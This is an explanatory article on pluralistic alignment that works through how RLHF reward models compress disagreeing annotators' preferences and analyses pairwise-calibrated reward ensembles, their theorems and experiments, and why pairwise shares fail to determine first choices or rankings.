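# Pluralistic alignment with ratings, rankings and multi-option choices

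## What does it mean to calibrate reward models to people who disagree?

Pluralistic alignment research tries to make AI systems reflect the spread of human preferences instead of a single average. Developers train language models, the systems behind chatbots, using people's judgements about which answers are better, but people disagree, often for good reasons.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025) surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 everyday prompts and picked one of four responses to each. In every country the choices centred on balanced responses, but a substantial proportion of people leaned distinctly towards religious and traditional values, or towards secular ones. The researchers had curated three of the four responses to differ in the values they expressed, so the survey shows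 that people disagree when offered such a choice, but it doesn't measure how often ordinary chatbot answers divide them.

One of the paper's illustrations makes a convenient running example. A user writes "I'm struggling with a loss." Response A offers comfort from faith. Response B is secular and points out that healing takes time. Add a response C, which offers sympathy and asks what would help. Now suppose that ten annotators, the people who give feedback on responses, hold these views:

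- four like A best, then C, then B;
- three like B best, then C, then A;
- three like C best, then B, then A.

### How feedback becomes a single score

The standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has two stages. First, annotators compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and developers train a reward model on the comparisons. The reward model is a neural network that computes a reward function, which gives each response to a prompt a score. It is typically a language model in which developers have replaced the word-predicting output layer with one that outputs a single number.

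In the second stage the developers adjust the language model itself so that it writes high-scoring responses. They maximise the average score minus a penalty, β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, usually the one before tuning. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, the paper that introduced pairwise calibration, give the known solution:

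probability of a response after tuning ∝ probability before tuning × exp(score / β)

When β is small, a modest lead in score makes the tuned model almost certain to give the higher-scoring response. A reward model can also steer a language model's output without tuning it. In best-of-N selection, the language model drafts N responses and the system returns the one with the highest score.

To get scores out of comparisons, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance of preferring one response to another is a logistic function of their score difference:

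P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) is the score of response A. Equal scores give each response a 50 percent chance of being preferred, and a gap of 0.85 gives the higher-scoring one about a 70 percent chance. The model treats annotators as interchangeable and every comparison as a noisy measurement on one underlying scale. It therefore fits the same gap whether a 70 percent result comes from ten people who all waver or from seven who firmly prefer one response and three who firmly prefer the other.

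Of the ten annotators, four prefer A to B, four prefer A to C, and three prefer B to C. If each pair comes up equally often, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores, centred on zero, are 0.41 for C, −0.14 for B and −0.28 for A. Response A gets the lowest score, even though more annotators rank it first than any other response. Tuning with β at 0.1 then multiplies the odds of C relative to A by nearly a thousand.

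This is a general property of the method. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, relay a proof by Siththaranjan and colleagues that fitting one Bradley–Terry score to a mixed population amounts to a Borda count, a voting rule that orders candidates by their average rank. The average ranks here are 1.7 for C, 2.1 for B and 2.2 for A. An and Du add that methods such as direct preference optimisation, which trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, still compress the judgements into one policy. Shapira, Xiong and Singh, in *Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models*, call the usual outcome "a single majoritarian compromise". "Majoritarian" is a little loose, since a Borda count can fail to choose a response that wins every head-to-head vote.

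Many datasets discard information before a model is even fit, by storing only the majority's answer to each comparison. A soft label is a training target that keeps the fraction. If 40% of people prefer A to B, the soft label is 0.4, while a majority label would be 0. Reproducing disagreement requires soft labels, but they are not enough if the model gives each response a single score, since the fit above fell short even with the exact fractions.

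Some evidence suggests that reward models do worse on contested responses. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 responses and compared the averages with the scores of six leading reward models. The correlation was substantially lower among the responses that raters disagreed about most. Part of the drop may be statistical, because responses that split raters tend to have middling averages, and correlations shrink when averages are close together, however good the reward model is.

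### Five ways to ask

A pairwise comparison is only one of the questions an annotator can be asked. The table shows how someone from the first group of four might answer five different questions.

| Format | What the annotator does | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparison | Picks the better of two responses | A over B |
| Best-of-slate choice | Picks the best of the slate, the set of responses on show | A |
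| Ranking | Orders the whole slate (full) or part of it (partial) | A, then C, then B; or only "A on top" |
| Rating | Grades each response on a fixed scale, say 1 to 5 | A: 5, C: 4, B: 2 |
| Comparison with a tie | Picks the better of two or calls them equal | A and C about equal |

Ratings, rankings and multi-option choices give overlapping information about a person's preferences. A full ranking determines every pairwise comparison and the best-of-slate choice. Choosing A from a slate of A, B and C shows that the person prefers A to the other two, but not which of those two they prefer. Ratings also give an order, possibly with ties, and some indication of how much the person likes each response. Someone who rates the three responses 5, 4 and 2 ranks them the same way as someone who rates them 3, 2 and 1, but probably likes all three more.

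Some datasets use these other formats. Zhang and colleagues also released Community Alignment, a dataset in which annotators choose from slates of four responses. At least ten people annotated each of 2,582 prompts. Besides its ratings, *Artificial Hivemind* has strong and weak preferences for 500 pairs of responses, with a tie option and 25 annotators per pair. Researchers sometimes reduce such data to pairwise choices. Halpern and colleagues built some of their comparisons from helpfulness ratings and dropped the ties from another dataset.

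The usual way to carry one score per response over to slates and rankings is the Plackett–Luce model. It imagines the annotator filling the ranking from the top, each time picking from the remaining responses with probability proportional to the exponential of the score. For three responses:

P(A, then C, then B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)) + exp(r(C))) × exp(r(C)) / (exp(r(B)) + exp(r(C)))

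A longer ranking adds one factor per place. The first factor alone is the probability that the annotator picks A as the best of the slate. With only two responses, the formula becomes the Bradley–Terry model, as Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) point out in *Calibrated Preference Learning*.

The extension does not remove the compression. With the scores fitted above, Plackett–Luce predicts that 24 percent of annotators pick A as the best response, 28 percent B and 48 percent C. The true shares are 40, 30 and 30 percent. Fitting the scores to these first choices instead reproduces the shares exactly, but the model then predicts that 57 percent of annotators prefer A to B, when only 40 percent do. No single set of scores fits both the first choices and the pairwise preferences of these ten people.

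### Ensembles and pairwise calibration

Halpern and colleagues replace the single reward function with an ensemble: a small set of reward functions with weights that sum to one. On any pair of responses, each function votes with its whole weight for the response it scores higher. Write p̂ for the total weight that prefers the first response to the second, and p for the pairwise share, the fraction of annotators with that preference. The ensemble is ε-pairwise calibrated if

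average of (p̂ − p)² ≤ ε

where the average runs over prompts and over pairs of responses that the base language model generates for them. At ε = 0 the match is perfect. The square root of ε is easier to read: an ε of 0.01 allows a typical miss of ten percentage points.

Suppose three reward functions rank the responses A, C, B (weight 0.5), B, C, A (weight 0.3) and C, B, A (weight 0.2). They compare with the ten annotators as follows.

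| Pair | Pairwise share | Ensemble's share | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| A over C | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| B over C | 0.3 | 0.3 + 0 = 0.3 | 0 |

If the three pairs are equally likely, the average error is about 0.007. Moving a tenth of the weight from the first function to the third reduces the error to zero. Under the same voting rule, the lowest average error for any single reward function is 0.137, which it achieves by taking the majority side on every pair.

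The definition uses only the order of the scores, not their margins. Halpern and colleagues chose this mainly because it keeps the mathematics tractable, and they treat it as an approximation of what tuned models do when β is small. At larger values of β, a tuned model still sometimes produces the lower-scored response, so the outputs can differ from the shares even when the votes match them. A more philosophical argument for using order alone appears in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026), which notes that if comparisons are the only access anyone has to rewards, it is unclear whether a true numerical reward exists beyond the order.

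Training does not require a record of which annotator gave which response, and the reward functions do not represent particular annotators or demographic groups. Different populations can produce the same pairwise shares, so the shares cannot reveal the exact mixture of people behind them. The aim is to find any ensemble of reward functions that matches the shares.

The preferences an ensemble has to match depend on which responses the base model writes. Zhang and colleagues sampled sets of four responses from language models and found that, averaged across the models, only 15 percent of the sets contained any response with traditional values. If a base model almost never produces response A, pairs that include A barely affect the average, so an ensemble could have a tiny ε and still be badly wrong about what share of people prefer A.

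### Matching a population is different from being confident

In machine learning, calibration usually refers to how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 30 percent of the days for which she gave a 30 percent chance of rain. Similarly, a language model is well calibrated if 80 percent of the answers it marks as 80 percent certain are correct. That test needs correct answers to check against, which pairwise calibration doesn't have. The 0.4 for A over B is the share of people who prefer A, not an estimate of the chance that A is really better. A language model could be badly overconfident about facts even if its ensemble of reward functions matched the population perfectly. Thies and colleagues distinguish one more sense, in which the probabilities that a single reward model assigns to outcomes should match how often those outcomes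 occur.

The rain test and the squared error of Halpern and colleagues also average differently. The rain test pools all days with the same forecast, so errors can cancel. In an example from Thies and colleagues, a forecaster gives a 30 percent chance of rain in two kinds of weather, and it rains on 20 percent of the days in one and 40 percent in the other. If the two groups of days are equally large, she passes the test. The squared error compares the two shares on each pair before averaging, so these errors would not cancel.

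### What a calibrated ensemble is for

Halpern and colleagues propose tuning a separate language model to each reward function, which produces a weighted set of models. They describe three ways to use this set, adapted from earlier work by Sorensen and colleagues.

The system can query every model and either show the user several views side by side or distil them into one consensus statement. Side by side, the grieving user would see A, B and C together. This approach suits advice and brainstorming, and the weights hardly matter.

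The system can also let the user state a preference and then answer using the reward model that fits it best. Someone who wants religious comfort always gets A, provided that the ensemble contains a reward model that favours it.

The system can also sample one model at random for each request, in proportion to the models' weights. With weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and if each model returns its favourite, 40 percent of users receive A, 30 percent B and 30 percent C. Over many requests, the mix of answers matches the mix of people. Individual users may not be better off, though. A user drawn at random from the same population has a 34 percent chance of getting their own first choice (0.4² + 0.3² + 0.3²), compared with 40 percent if the system always serves A. Halpern and colleagues recommend sampling especially for creative work because it preserves variety across the population. On highly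 contested or sensitive questions, they think a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer than any kind of matching.

Sampling also exposes a gap in the definition, because pairwise calibration checks the reward functions on two responses at a time, while users receive the response that a function ranks highest among everything its model might write. Halpern and colleagues prove their guarantees and run their experiments for pairs. They acknowledge that matching people's judgements on pairs does not ensure a match on larger sets, and that capturing judgements on larger sets would take rankings or best-of-slate choices. The broader question is which kinds of feedback carry enough information to find a socially desirable outcome when people disagree. An and Du call this "ballot design" and list it among the field's open questions.

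The matching requirement is easy to restate for each format. Under first-choice calibration, the ensemble must reproduce first-choice shares; under ranking calibration, the shares of whole rankings; and under rating calibration, the distribution of ratings. It is much less obvious what each format reveals about a population, and which guarantees for pairs still hold when annotators choose from a slate, rank it or rate it.

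## What has been proved and tested for pairwise comparisons?

Halpern and colleagues prove four theorems and a lemma about pairwise calibration, then train ensembles on four datasets. They published the work at NeurIPS 2025, a machine learning conference. The preprint has the same abstract and contains the full proofs.

The theorems assume that every annotator can order any two responses without ties, and that each annotator has a reward function that reproduces all of their preferences. Under these assumptions, an ensemble that gives every annotator's reward function equal weight is perfectly calibrated. Nobody could build this ensemble, because it is as large as the population and developers never see anyone's complete reward function. The theorems address how close a smaller ensemble can come to perfect calibration.

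### Exact calibration is hard to compute

The m responses to a single prompt form m(m − 1)/2 pairs. A ranking can be written as a list with one entry per pair, which is 1 if the ranking puts the pair's first response above its second and 0 otherwise. With the pairs A over B, A over C and B over C, the ranking A, C, B is (1, 1, 0) and the ranking B, C, A is (0, 0, 1). A population's pairwise shares are a weighted average of such lists, and for the ten annotators they are (0.4, 0.4, 0.3). All possible weighted averages form a solid called the linear ordering polytope, with the rankings as its corners.

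Some sets of shares cannot come from any group of people with consistent rankings. Suppose 90 percent of people prefer A to B, 90 percent prefer B to C, and 90 percent prefer C to A. Anyone with a consistent ranking can hold at most two of these three preferences, so the shares can add up to at most 200 percent, but these add up to 270 percent.

Carathéodory's theorem guarantees that any point in the solid is a weighted average of at most m(m − 1)/2 + 1 corners. An exact ensemble therefore needs at most four reward functions for three responses and 4,951 for a hundred. Micha's lecture slides, *Towards Pluralistic Alignment*, give a smaller limit, the lesser of m and the number of annotators. That cannot be right in general if m counts responses, because with three responses the solid is three-dimensional and averages of three corners only fill flat triangles inside it.

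A modest ensemble exists, but Theorem 1 shows that finding one is NP-hard, even for a single prompt with every pairwise share known exactly. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no algorithm can find one in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

The proof starts from minimum feedback arc set, a problem already known to be hard. Given arrows between items, the task is to order the items so that as few arrows as possible point backwards. One example is ranking football teams so that the fewest results contradict the table. The number of backward arrows is a linear function of a ranking's zeros and ones, so its minimum over the whole solid occurs at a corner, which is a ranking.

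If someone had a fast method for finding exact ensembles, they could test whether a list of shares lies inside the solid by running the method on the list and checking whether the result reproduces the shares. A theorem by Grötschel, Lovász and Schrijver converts a fast test of this kind into a fast way to minimise linear functions over the solid. The minimum here is a whole number, so a close approximation can be rounded to the exact answer. A fast calibration method would therefore give a fast way to solve the ordering problem.

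The result concerns exact matching as the number of responses grows. A standard linear program finds the right weights immediately for three responses, which have only six possible rankings, but twenty responses have more than two quintillion.

### How many reward functions are enough?

A small ensemble is enough if some error is allowed. Theorem 2 guarantees that an ε-pairwise calibrated ensemble exists with k = 1/(4ε) reward functions, rounded up. The proof draws k annotators at random, with replacement, and gives each one's reward function a weight of 1/k.

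Consider a pair on which a fraction p of the population prefers the first response. The number of drawn annotators who share that preference, T, follows a binomial distribution with variance kp(1 − p). The ensemble's vote is T/k, which equals p on average, so

expected squared error = kp(1 − p)/k² = p(1 − p)/k ≤ 1/(4k) ≤ ε

because p(1 − p) is never more than 1/4. The same bound holds after averaging over prompts and pairs. If a randomly drawn ensemble has an expected error of at most 1/(4k), at least one ensemble must do that well.

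Twenty-five reward functions are therefore enough to keep the typical miss to ten percentage points, and 100 are enough to keep it to five. These numbers don't depend on the size of the population or the number of possible prompts. With eight functions, the number used in the experiments, the error is guaranteed to be at most 0.031, which is a typical miss of about 18 points. Well-chosen weights can do much better than random draws. For example, the ten annotators hold only three distinct rankings, so three functions match them perfectly.

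The theorem proves that such an ensemble exists but doesn't show how to train one, because the construction uses the complete reward functions of real annotators. It also bounds only the average error, so the ensemble's error on particular pairs can be much larger.

### Pruning the outliers

A calibrated ensemble could still contain a reward function that most people would find objectionable, and developers might tune a language model to it. Halpern and colleagues therefore define a disagreement score, Φ, as the probability that a reward function and a random annotator rank a random pair of responses differently. Micha describes the same aim using the Kemeny score from voting theory, which counts the pairwise disagreements between a ranking and the voters. Among the ten annotators, the ranking C, B, A has a disagreement score of 0.37, the lowest possible, while A, C, B and B, C, A both score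 0.5.

For a chosen β of at least 2, a reward function is an outlier if

Φ > β × (lowest achievable Φ) + (β + 1)√ε

Under Theorem 3, outliers make up at most 1/(β − 1) of the weight in any ε-pairwise calibrated ensemble. If developers remove them all, the error is at most (√ε + 1/(β − 1))².

The proof uses the reward function closest to the ensemble's combined votes as a centre. The centre's distance from the combined votes equals its average distance from the members. By Markov's inequality, at most 1/(β − 1) of the ensemble's weight lies more than β − 1 times that distance from the centre. The other members are therefore within β times that distance of the combined votes. Using the ensemble's votes in place of the true shares adds the extra (β + 1)√ε. Deleting the most distant members, up to 1/(β − 1) of the weight, requires only the ensemble's own votes and changes the vote on any pair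 by at most that fraction.

This guarantee is weak when people disagree a lot. A reward function that takes the minority side on every pair has the highest possible disagreement score. For the ten annotators, that score is 0.63, but the threshold at β = 2 is at least 0.73, so no reward function can count as an outlier. The same would hold for a population as divided as the one in MultiPref, one of the datasets in the experiments, where the majority side averages 63 percent. If the majority averages 84 percent, as on the least divided dataset, β can rise to about 5, where outliers may still hold a quarter of the weight.

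A more basic worry is that a function that faithfully represents a small minority can score as badly as one that represents nobody, so pruning by this score doesn't distinguish them.

### Learning from a finite number of votes

In practice developers have a sample of N pairs, with n annotators for each. The observed fraction on a pair varies around the true share, which inflates the measured error. Lemma 1 gives the amount:

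expected measured error = true error + C, where C = average of p(1 − p)/n

The derivation splits the gap between the ensemble's vote and the observed fraction into the ensemble's error and the sampling error. When the gap is squared, the cross term averages to zero because the observed fraction is correct on average. The average squared gap is therefore the true squared error plus the variance of the observed fraction.

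With four annotators and a true share of 0.4, C is 0.06, so even a perfect ensemble would appear to miss by about 24 percentage points. This does not bias the choice between ensembles, because C is the same for all of them. The lemma also holds for n = 1, because a single random annotator's vote, though very noisy, is correct on average. A majority label is not correct on average, because adding annotators pushes it towards 0 when the true share is 0.4.

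Theorem 4 limits how far the measured error can stray from its expected value. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap for every ensemble of k functions is at most

√(2d′ ln(eN/d′)/N) + √(ln(1/δ)/(2N)), where d′ = 20(d + 1)k ln(2(d + 1)k)

Here d is the VC dimension, the largest number of pairs on which reward functions of the chosen type can produce every possible pattern of preferences. If developers train only a linear output layer on a fixed representation of ℓ numbers, d is at most ℓ. The proof relies on the fact that, as the number of pairs grows, individual reward functions of the chosen type can produce far fewer patterns than are possible. Combining k functions and choosing their weights multiplies the number of patterns, but not by enough to fit arbitrary noise.

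The bound covers all ensembles at once, so it applies to whichever one a training procedure finds. However, its constants are too large for it to be useful at current dataset sizes. For eight functions and a representation of 4,096 numbers, the width of the Llama-3-8B language model, d′ is about 7.3 million. The bound then falls below 1, the largest possible error, only after about 39 million pairs, while the largest dataset in the experiments has 263,256. The bound's scaling is more useful. Apart from logarithmic factors, the data needed grow in proportion to k times d, which favours small ensembles.

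### Training one reward model at a time

Optimising all the reward functions and weights together would be too expensive, so Halpern and colleagues use a heuristic called forward stagewise additive modelling.

1. Turn a language model already tuned on example answers into a reward model. Train it so that the logistic function of the score difference on each pair is close to the soft label, using squared error.
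2. On each pair, compute the residual: the observed fraction minus the ensemble's current vote.
3. Train a new reward model from the same starting point, with the residual as its target. Leave the earlier models unchanged.
4. Add the new model and choose all the weights again to minimise the squared error on the training data.
5. Repeat until the ensemble reaches a set size or the error on validation data stops falling.

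The example of the ten annotators shows how well this can work in principle. The best single function ranks the options C, B, A, which leaves residuals of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.3. All three are positive, so the most useful function to add ranks them A, B, C. Weighting the two functions 0.63 and 0.37 reduces the error from 0.137 to 0.002. But no annotator ranks the options A, B, C, and neither function puts B first, though three annotators do.

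The published formula for the third step can move the ensemble the wrong way. Suppose that 60 percent of annotators prefer the first response and the ensemble's vote for it is 50 percent. The residual is 0.1, and a reward model fitted to output 0.1 strongly prefers the second response. If the same pair is listed in the opposite order, the residual is −0.1, and the model learns the opposite preference.

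Requiring the weights to sum to one gives a consistent target. If the new model gets weight α and the old weights are multiplied by 1 − α, the new model's vote must be p̂ + (p − p̂)/α to close the gap. In this example, with α at 0.2, that is a full vote for the first response. Halpern and colleagues say their residuals can be negative or exceed 1. This target can do both, but p − p̂ can never exceed 1, so their code may have used something closer to this target than to the printed formula.

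They also give two accounts of which parameters they trained. In the main text they train only the output layer, but in the appendix they fine-tune the whole model. The simple limit on d for a linear output layer does not apply under full fine-tuning.

### Experiments on four datasets

The experiments needed datasets with several votes on each pair, which are uncommon. Halpern and colleagues found or constructed four.

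| Dataset | Pairs | Average annotators per pair | Average majority share | Who voted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 9,413 | 4 | 63% | Crowdworkers and experts |
| PersonalLLM | 263,256 | 10 | 76% | Reward models |
| HelpSteer2 | 21,000 | 3.5 | 74% | Human annotators |
| Reddit TL;DR | 3,217 | 7.56 | 84% | Human annotators |

In the largest dataset, all the votes come from reward models with different objectives rather than from people. The figure for HelpSteer2 looks like a count of responses, since the dataset has two responses for each of about 11,000 prompts.

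MultiPref's majority share of 63 percent is lower than the 69 percent that four coin flips would average. The votes therefore can't be four independent draws from one population, which is what Lemma 1 assumes. Two crowdworkers and two experts judged each pair, and systematic disagreement between those groups could explain the low share, as could a selection of contested pairs.

On each dataset, the researchers trained eight reward models based on Llama-3-8B, with one pass through the data, and measured the error on held-out prompts. They compared this with the lowest error any single deterministic reward function could achieve, by taking the majority side on every held-out pair. On all four datasets, ensembles of just two to four reward models had a lower error than that minimum. Gains tapered off at around six models.

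Halpern and colleagues then checked whether the reward models in an ensemble differed. For each of 50 prompts, they generated 100 responses, had every reward model rank them, and computed Kendall correlations between the rankings. A correlation of 1 means identical rankings, −1 means reversed rankings, and 0 means that two models agree on half of the pairs of responses. The reported correlations range from −0.33 to 0.69 on MultiPref, −0.06 to 0.43 on HelpSteer2, 0.15 to 0.35 on PersonalLLM and 0.22 to 0.50 on Reddit TL;DR. The second model trained on MultiPref correlates negatively with six of the other seven.

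The models are clearly not copies of each other. It is harder to tell whether they represent distinct human viewpoints, because two models that scored responses at random would also have a correlation near zero. The paper's examples, which use prompts the researchers picked by hand, show fairly mild differences. On a prompt asking whether the Bible is based on facts, five reward models all favoured cautious answers, some of which stressed spiritual value and others historical accuracy. On a prompt about the most difficult sport, the first and fifth models favoured the same response.

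### Is the error floor a fair comparison?

The floor applies only to a reward function that gives all the weight to one response. A single Bradley–Terry model also predicts probabilities, which can be much closer to the shares. For the ten annotators, the Bradley–Terry scores fitted earlier have an average squared error of 0.004, compared with a floor of 0.137. The ensemble of two functions has a slightly lower error of 0.002, but nearly all of the improvement over the floor comes from allowing fractional weights.

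A reward function that has learned nothing and gives every response the same score can still have a lower error than the floor. It predicts 50 percent on every pair, so if the majority share on a pair is q, its squared error is (q − 0.5)². The best deterministic function has an error of (1 − q)². The first error minus the second is q − 0.75. For the average majority shares in the table, the constant prediction's error is 0.12 below the floor on MultiPref and 0.01 below it on HelpSteer2, but 0.01 above it on PersonalLLM and 0.09 above it on Reddit TL;DR.

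Beating the floor on MultiPref is therefore weak evidence that an ensemble has learned who prefers what. The result on Reddit TL;DR is more impressive, particularly because the floor uses the held-out majority votes, which no trained model would have. A single probabilistic model might beat the floor there too.

In their appendix, Halpern and colleagues note that the Bradley–Terry model can be fitted directly to soft labels, and that under this model the size of the score gap can be inferred from the vote fraction. But when they evaluate a single reward function, they treat its output as binary and report no calibration error for probabilistic output. One defence of this choice is that their definition rests on a small-β approximation, under which only the order of the scores matters.

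That defence depends on how developers tune the model. If β = 1 and two responses were equally likely before tuning, the tuned model chooses between them with exactly the Bradley–Terry probabilities. One model could then reproduce a mixed population's preference shares about as well as its scores fit them. Unlike an ensemble, it still could not offer users several coherent viewpoints to choose from.

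Some disagreements also don't fit on a single scale. If three equally large groups rank the options A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, then two thirds of people prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. The best Bradley–Terry model predicts 50 percent for each pair, with a squared error of 0.028, while three reward functions, one for each group, match the shares exactly. Training one Bradley–Terry model on the same soft labels would have shown how much of the ensembles' advantage comes from disagreements like this.

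## Does matching pairwise shares also match first choices and full rankings?

No. Two populations can have identical pairwise shares and different favourites. Consider three populations judging responses A, B and C:

- **Polarised:** half the people rank the responses A, B, C and half rank them C, B, A.
- **Evenly spread:** a sixth of the people hold each of the six possible rankings.
- **Cyclic:** a third rank the responses A, B, C, a third B, C, A, and a third C, A, B.

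| Share of people who | Polarised | Evenly spread | Cyclic |
|---|---|---|---|
| prefer A to B | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| prefer B to C | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| prefer C to A | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| rank A first | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| rank B first | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| rank C first | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Every pairwise share is a half in both the polarised and the evenly spread populations, so no number of pairwise votes could distinguish them. But a third of the evenly spread population ranks B first, while nobody in the polarised population does.

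### How much the pairwise shares leave open

Anyone who ranks B first prefers it to both A and C, so B's first-choice share can't exceed the smaller of its pairwise shares against A and C. It also can't fall below the sum of those two shares minus one, because everyone who doesn't rank B first prefers A or C to it. When both pairwise shares are a half, B's first-choice share could be anywhere from zero to a half. It is a half when half the people rank the responses B, A, C and the rest rank them C, A, B.

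The range of possible first-choice shares is narrower when people mostly agree. If 90 percent prefer B to A and 90 percent prefer B to C, between 80 and 90 percent rank B first. With majorities of 84 percent, the average in the Reddit TL;DR data, the range is 68 to 84 percent. With majorities of 63 percent, the average in MultiPref, it is 26 to 63 percent. So pairwise shares are least informative about favourites on contested prompts, the prompts pluralistic alignment is meant for.

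Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that recovering first-choice shares on larger sets from pairwise data alone is "information-theoretically infeasible", so neither more annotators nor a better algorithm would help. A distribution over the six rankings of three responses has five free numbers, and the pairwise shares give only three constraints on them. With ten responses, there are 45 pairwise shares and more than 3.6 million rankings.

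### First choices don't determine pairwise shares either

In both the evenly spread and cyclic populations, each response is the first choice of a third of the members. But two thirds of the cyclic population prefer A to B, compared with half of the evenly spread population.

The ambiguity comes from the people who pick C, since their choice doesn't show whether they prefer A or B. The share who prefer A to B can be as low as A's first-choice share, if everyone who picks C prefers B, or as high as one minus B's first-choice share, if they all prefer A. Here that range runs from one third to two thirds. An ensemble that matches first choices perfectly could therefore miss a pairwise share by as much as the fraction of people who chose neither A nor B. With four responses and evenly divided first choices, the error could be 50 percentage points.

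This matters when the most popular response isn't available. Suppose an ensemble matches first choices among A, B and C, but the base model rarely writes anything like C. The system then mostly has to choose between A and B, and its training data doesn't record which of those two the people who chose C prefer.

### What a sampled ensemble gives its users

Suppose the real population is evenly spread across the six possible rankings of responses A, B and C, and developers build an ensemble of two equally weighted reward functions, one ranking the responses A, B, C and the other C, B, A. The ensemble is perfectly pairwise calibrated. If the system samples one tuned model for each request, and each model returns its top-ranked response, users receive A half the time, C half the time and B never. The third of users who prefer B therefore never receive their favourite response. Showing the models'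 answers side by side or letting users choose a model wouldn't help, because neither model produces B.

An idealised version of Halpern and colleagues' stagewise training method would produce exactly this ensemble. If the first function ranks the responses A, B, C, its vote is off by a half on every pair, always in the same direction, so the best function to add ranks them C, B, A. Weighting the two equally then brings the error to zero, and training stops. Real reward models have to fit thousands of prompts at once, so their functions won't reverse each other so exactly. Still, once the pairwise shares match, adding a function that puts B first would not improve the training objective.

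The ten annotators from the running example show the same problem. Three reward functions can match their pairwise shares of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.3 exactly:

- C, B, A with weight 0.6;
- A, B, C with weight 0.3;
- A, C, B with weight 0.1.

No member of the ensemble puts B first, though three of the ten annotators do. Sampling from the ensemble gives a random user their favourite 34 percent of the time, the same rate as sampling in proportion to the annotators' true first choices. But people who like C best receive it 60 percent of the time, people who like A best receive it 40 percent of the time, and people who like B best never receive it.

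The problem can get worse with more responses. Add a response D, and suppose that two thirds of people rank B first and the other third rank it last. Within each group, a third of people order the remaining responses A, C, D, a third C, D, A, and a third D, A, C. Three equally weighted reward functions match every pairwise share in this population, with the rankings A, B, C, D; C, B, D, A; and D, B, A, C. B is the first choice of two thirds of people and beats every other response by two to one, but the ensemble never returns it because all three functions rank it second. Pairwise data therefore can't always distinguish a response that most people rank first and the rest rank last from one that everybody ranks second.

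A short derivation shows how bad this can get with m responses. Let s be the share of people whose favourite is B. At most 1 − s of the population prefer any particular rival to B. If no reward function puts B first, each one ranks at least one rival above it, so the weights that prefer a rival to B, added up over all m − 1 rivals, come to at least 1. Perfect pairwise calibration makes these weights equal to the population's shares. Therefore

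(m − 1)(1 − s) ≥ 1, and so s ≤ (m − 2)/(m − 1)

The limit is 50 percent for three responses, 67 percent for four and 89 percent for ten. Extending the four-response example to larger sets of responses always reaches the limit.

These worst cases depend on each model returning its top response. With a larger β, the setting that keeps a tuned model close to the original, a model also returns its second-ranked response fairly often. Suppose a reward function scores three responses 2, 1 and 0, and all three were equally likely before tuning. The model then returns the middle response about 24 percent of the time if β is 1, but only about once in 22,000 requests if β is 0.1. An ensemble of randomly drawn annotators' own reward functions would also tend to include some that rank B first, but developers can't build such an ensemble from pairwise votes.

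### When the system shows several responses

In *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, Cai and Zheng (2026) study systems that write k responses and let the user pick one. They define a system's win rate against a single-response rival as the chance that a random user likes at least one of the k responses at least as much as the rival's. They prove that a system can guarantee a win rate of k/(k + 1), or two thirds when k = 2, for any population of users, and that no system can guarantee more in general.

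If a system guarantees a win rate of f, where f is above a half, it must sometimes write each response that more than a 1 − f share of users like best. Otherwise a rival could always write the missing response and push the system's win rate below f. For example, a system that guarantees two thirds must sometimes write any response that more than a third of users like best.

A pairwise-calibrated ensemble can break this rule. Suppose half the users rank the responses B, A, C and half rank them C, A, B. An ensemble of the rankings A, B, C and C, B, A is calibrated, because every pairwise share is one half for both the users and the ensemble. It shows users its top choices, A and C. Against a rival that always writes B, it wins only with the half who like C best. Showing B and C instead would give every user their favourite.

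The win rate of a single response is an average of pairwise shares, so developers can calculate it from pairwise data. The win rate of two or more responses together isn't such an average. For example, the win rate of A and C together against B is one minus B's first-choice share among all three, which pairwise shares don't determine.

Cai and Zheng also show that methods which train a single model can settle on the one response that the majority prefers. This can happen with RLHF and with Nash learning from human feedback, which aims for a model with at least a 50 percent win rate against any other. Drawing more samples then just repeats the same answer, and the model's guaranteed win rate stays close to a half however many samples are drawn. An ensemble of conflicting reward functions avoids this collapse, but it can still omit a popular response.

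Their own method avoids the problem by training for the comparison that users will make. They imagine k + 1 players who each write one response to the same prompt, trying to produce the one that users prefer to all the others. When every player uses the same strategy and none can gain by changing it, drawing k independent responses from that strategy achieves the k/(k + 1) guarantee.

### A hierarchy of calibration

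Thies and colleagues study how the different matching requirements relate in general for label ranking, in which a model receives a case and predicts a probability for every possible ordering of a fixed list of items. For example, a model might use someone's answers to a political survey to predict how they would rank the parties.

They define three main kinds of calibration. Each compares a prediction with what happened in all the cases where the model made that prediction.

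| Kind | What must occur as often as predicted | Closest feedback format |
|---|---|---|
| Full-rank | Each complete ranking | Full ranking |
| Sub-k | Each ordering of any k chosen items, wherever they appear in the complete ranking | Pairwise comparison, when k = 2 |
| Top-k | Each ordered list of items in the first k places | Best-of-slate choice, when k = 1 |

For full-rank calibration, the formal condition is

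P(observed ranking is π, given that the model predicted p) = p(π)

for every ranking π and every predicted distribution p. The other two apply the same condition to part of the ranking. With three items, "A before B" covers the rankings A, B, C; A, C, B; and C, A, B, and a sub-2 calibrated model must get their combined probability right. "A first and B second" covers only A, B, C.

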